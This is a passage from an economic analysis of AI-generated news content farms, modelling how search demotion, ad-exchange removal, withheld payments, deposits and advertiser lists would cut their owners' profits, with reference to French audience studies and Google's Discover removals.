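This is a fairly large site. DreamScheme, the network that Saporta and Gantman exposed, averaged about 5,000 visits a day on each of its sites. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) found that, in France, 87% of the AI-generated news sites people visited had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month. Some owners aim higher, though. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French technology site Next who has tracked these sites since 2024, said that owners hope to earn thousands of dollars a day from Google Discover (Waugh, 2025, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*).

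### One lever at a time

A lever here is any measure that could reduce the owner's profit. The table shows the effect of each lever when applied separately to the two versions of the site.

| Lever | Profit with bought visitors | Profit with free search visitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,950 | $40,950 |
| Revenue per visit halves | −$10,650 | $19,350 |
| Exchanges withhold the last 30 days' income | −$10,650 | $19,350 |
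| Exchanges cut the site off after 10 days | −$50 | $4,950 |
| Google stops sending visitors after 10 days | $10,950 | $4,950 |
| Opening a seller account costs $2,000 | $8,950 | $38,950 |

Halving revenue costs both versions of the site $21,600, but the bought-traffic version made a profit of only $10,950. A fall of about 25% in revenue per visit would wipe out that profit, while the search-fed version would stay profitable until the fall reached about 95%.

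The loss of $10,650 assumes that the owner keeps buying visitors for 60 days. But an owner who pays 5 cents for each visitor and earns back 3.6 cents loses $140 a day and would probably stop within a week. Lower prices can therefore close a site that buys its traffic without costing its owner much.

Withholding 30 days' income gives the same totals only because 30 days is half the site's life. It does more damage to the owner, who has already paid for the visitors by the time the exchange refuses to pay. The bought-traffic site would then have to run for 108 days to break even, and the search-fed site for 33.

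Cutting the site off after 10 days leaves the owner who buys traffic with a $50 loss, assuming the owner paid for all 1,000 pages in advance. Nagornov and colleagues write that AutoBait's sites could each publish dozens of articles a day. If the owner instead paid for pages as they were published, at 30 a day, the owner would have paid for only 300 by day 10 and would be $1,525 ahead.

The search-fed site recovers the cost of its pages in just over three days, so Google would have to drop it before then to cause a loss. Dropping it on day 10 still removes $36,000 of the profit. But if 17% of the site's visits came free from Facebook and continued after Google dropped it, it would still make about $11,070.

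The cost of opening an account has little effect on a site that lasts 60 days. The $2,000 in the table is an assumption. It could represent a forfeited deposit or the price of borrowing someone else's identity.

Overall, bought-traffic sites are most sensitive to price, while search-fed sites are most sensitive to demotion and fast removal.

### If search visitors read fewer pages

The 7.2 cents comes from a visitor who opens eight pages of a slideshow. Visitors from search seem to read much less. Krug and Manach used a 20,000-person panel run by Médiamétrie, which measures audiences in France. In October 2025, AI-generated news sites had 1.73 million visitors and 4.36 million page views a day, or about 2.5 pages per visitor. Some people will have visited more than once in a day, so pages per visit were probably lower.

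A visit of 2.5 pages, with six ads per page at $1.50 per thousand, earns 2.25 cents. The search-fed site then makes $11,250 in 60 days, almost the same as the bought-traffic site. Halving its revenue, or withholding half of it, leaves $4,500, and cutting the site off after 10 days leaves nothing.

The difference in sensitivity to price therefore remains, because the search-fed site could still lose 83% of its revenue per visit before it lost money. But it no longer clearly survives a quick removal, because with realistic reading habits both versions roughly break even after 10 days.

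The bought-traffic site's profit is just as uncertain, because the example assumes that every ad slot fills. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, estimating what lost search visits might be worth, assume that publishers fill 75% to 90% of their slots. The bought-traffic site makes $6,630 if 90% of its slots fill and $150 if 75% do. Many arbitrage sites may already be so close to failing that even a small loss of bidders could close them. Owners who survive have probably found cheaper clicks or persuaded visitors to load more ads.

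### Who would have to act, and at what cost

No study has compared all these levers, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on the separate evidence for each. The dollar costs are for the example site.

| Lever | Who must act | Cost to them | How owners adapt | Harm to legitimate sites | Legal risk | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion lists | Advertisers, agencies | Vetting time, slightly dearer ads | Sell to less careful buyers, buy approved sites | High for small publishers left off | Low for an advertiser alone, higher for agencies | Fair: two large advertisers kept their results |
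| Exclusion lists and vendor labels | Advertisers, agencies, vendors | Vendor fees | New domains, tidier pages | Moderate, from wrong labels | Low, unless an agency uses journalism ratings | Good for detection, weak for lost income |
| Review before the first ad | Buying platforms, exchanges | Staff time for each site | Apply with clean pages, buy reviewed sites | Moderate: delays for new sites | Low | Weak |
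| Refusing ads that bring visitors | Social networks, sellers of recommendation ads | Up to $500 a day | New ad accounts, other sellers of clicks | Moderate: some publishers buy visitors | Low | One study, of misinformation sites |
| Demotion in search and Discover | Google | Staff time, complaints | New domains, social posts, bought clicks | High, because recovery is slow | Moderate, because Google dominates search | Fair for lost visits, weak for lost income |
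| Fast removal from exchanges | Exchanges, ad networks | About $120 to $340 a day | Other exchanges, shared accounts | High where sites share an account | Low if the contract allows it | Weak: no direct test |
| Withholding payment | Exchanges, ad networks | Refunds, disputes | Networks that pay sooner | High for a site wrongly accused | Moderate: owners may sue for the money | Arithmetic only |
| Identity checks and deposits | Exchanges, intermediaries | Checking costs | Borrowed identities, shared accounts | High for exiles and very small sites | Low to moderate: privacy | No direct test |
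| Public exposure | Journalists, campaigners | Long investigations | New names and domains | Low if the report is accurate | High: lawsuits, demands for records | One case with two possible causes |

The social network that sells the clicks receives $30,000 from the bought-traffic site over 60 days, compared with the owner's $10,950. It also has more to lose than an exchange. The network could lose $500 a day, and an exchange could lose about $340 a day in commission. Both figures are upper limits, because the network can sell the same space to another advertiser and the exchange can earn commission on its other sites.

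Exchanges may also depend less on bad sites than the sites depend on them. According to Johansson and colleagues, Bozarth and Budak found that the top ten credible ad servers accounted for 66.7% of fake-news ad traffic but earned only a small part of their revenue from it. If the same is true of content farms, a few large companies could cut off most of the farms' income at little cost to themselves.

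Reviewing a site before it shows its first ad would avoid the need to remove it quickly later. Adobe's *Brand safety and media quality* describes a review of every new domain before Adobe's DSP will buy space on it, including a check for generic content and duplicate domains. Adobe doesn't say how many sites it rejects. A rejection would stop the site from earning money through that platform, but would do little to discourage the owner from trying again, because an owner could apply with 30 pages, which would cost at most $67.50.

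### What Google's recent actions suggest

Google has become more active against these sites. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes signs that the August update concentrated on mass-generated articles. Google then removed nine French AI-generated news sites from Discover on the night of 3 to 4 November. These sites had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover showed in France, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). Several used the names of established newspapers or magazines. Google's notice to one publisher cited scaled content abuse and cloaking, which means showing Google a different page from the one visitors see. Le Fil IA's article is an AI-written summary of reporting by Next, so the details need some caution.

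Eight of the nine sites had regularly appeared in a published top ten of AI-generated news sites, so Google seems to have acted long after they became successful.

A newer measure could work sooner. Discover now uses some of Google Search's signals for detecting AI slop, and its eligibility check filters out low-quality content and pages that break Google's policies (Southern, 2026, *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*). If the check catches the example site before its first visitor arrives, the owner loses the full $2,250. Southern's article appeared on 4 December, so it is too early to tell how many farms the check will catch.

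Earlier enforcement did not stop the French sites from growing. GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) put their audience at 23 million people in April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population, up from 15.7 million six months earlier. GESTE represents online publishers that compete with these sites, but the figures come from Médiamétrie's panel. The two studies used slightly different lists of sites, which may explain part of the increase.

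The sources of visitors also changed. In October 2025, 77% of visits came from Google and 10% from Meta. By April, Google's share was just over 60% and Meta's was 17%. Owners may have been trying to depend less on Google. But the shift may not be real, because the earlier study counted a visit as coming from whichever site the person had open just before, even if they didn't click a link there. If the shift is real, demotion by Google will become less effective unless Meta also acts.

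### Levers that work only in combination

Fast removal and withheld payment work much better together. Suppose exchanges catch some sites on day 10, before the first payment, and keep everything those sites have earned, while the other sites run for 60 days. A bought-traffic site loses $7,250, the cost of its visitors and pages, if it is caught, and makes $10,950 if it isn't. An owner with many such sites would lose money overall if exchanges caught more than about 60% of them.

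Search-fed sites are harder to discourage. A site caught on day 10 loses only the $2,250 it spent on pages, while one that escapes makes $40,950, so exchanges would have to catch about 95% of these sites. At 2.5 pages per visit, they would have to catch about 83%. A detector this strict would probably also flag more honest publishers, who could each lose a month's income.

These calculations assume that the owner pays for new pages each time, but Waugh reports that operators often just move to new addresses when someone exposes them. Removal therefore also needs identity checks.

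Repeated removal also makes the cost of an account matter. Suppose exchanges remove a site every 10 days but pay what it has earned, and the owner moves the same pages to a new domain each time. Over 60 days the owner needs six accounts, which cost $12,000 at $2,000 each. The bought-traffic business then loses $1,050. The search-fed business would still make $28,950 if each new domain attracted 10,000 visits on its first day, but a new domain is unlikely to do that.

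A $2,000 deposit would be too much for many honest publishers, such as the local newspaper in the earlier example, which earns $1,800 a month from ads. An exchange could instead hold back part of a new site's first payments and release the full amount after a few months of good conduct. The owner of a short-lived farm would lose the withheld money.

Action against owners could reach many sites at once. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that fewer than 300 operators run most of the AI-generated news sites Manach has found, an average of more than 25 each. Krug and Manach found that one publisher's sites reached 7.3 million of the 15.7 million people who visited such sites in October 2025. Closing that publisher's accounts could do more than blocking hundreds of small domains.

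Demotion also needs support from companies that sell clicks. If Google dropped the example site on day 10, the owner could start buying visitors at 5 cents each. Earning 7.2 cents a visit, the site would finish its 60 days with a profit of $15,950, compared with $4,950 if the owner bought none. Social networks could prevent this by refusing the site's ads. A site whose visitors read only 2.5 pages would lose 2.75 cents on each visitor it bought, so its owner would first have to turn the articles into slideshows or add more ads, which would make the site easier to recognise as MFA.

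Buyers' lists need wide adoption for a different reason. The bought-traffic site would close if its revenue per visit fell by 25%, but a few careful advertisers may not be enough to cause that fall. According to the Forum on Information and Democracy, one obstacle for alternatives to the automated market is how easy large technology companies' buying tools are to use. The lists would probably reach the small companies that rely on those tools only if DSPs excluded farms by default.

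Google could use most of these levers by itself against many farms that rely on search traffic. Google sends the French sites most of their visitors, and Waugh reports that their ads run through AdSense. Google could demote a site, close its owner's account and withhold the unpaid balance on the same day. An owner who relies on Facebook and other exchanges is harder to stop, because Meta would have to refuse the owner's ads and several exchanges would have to close the owner's accounts at about the same time.
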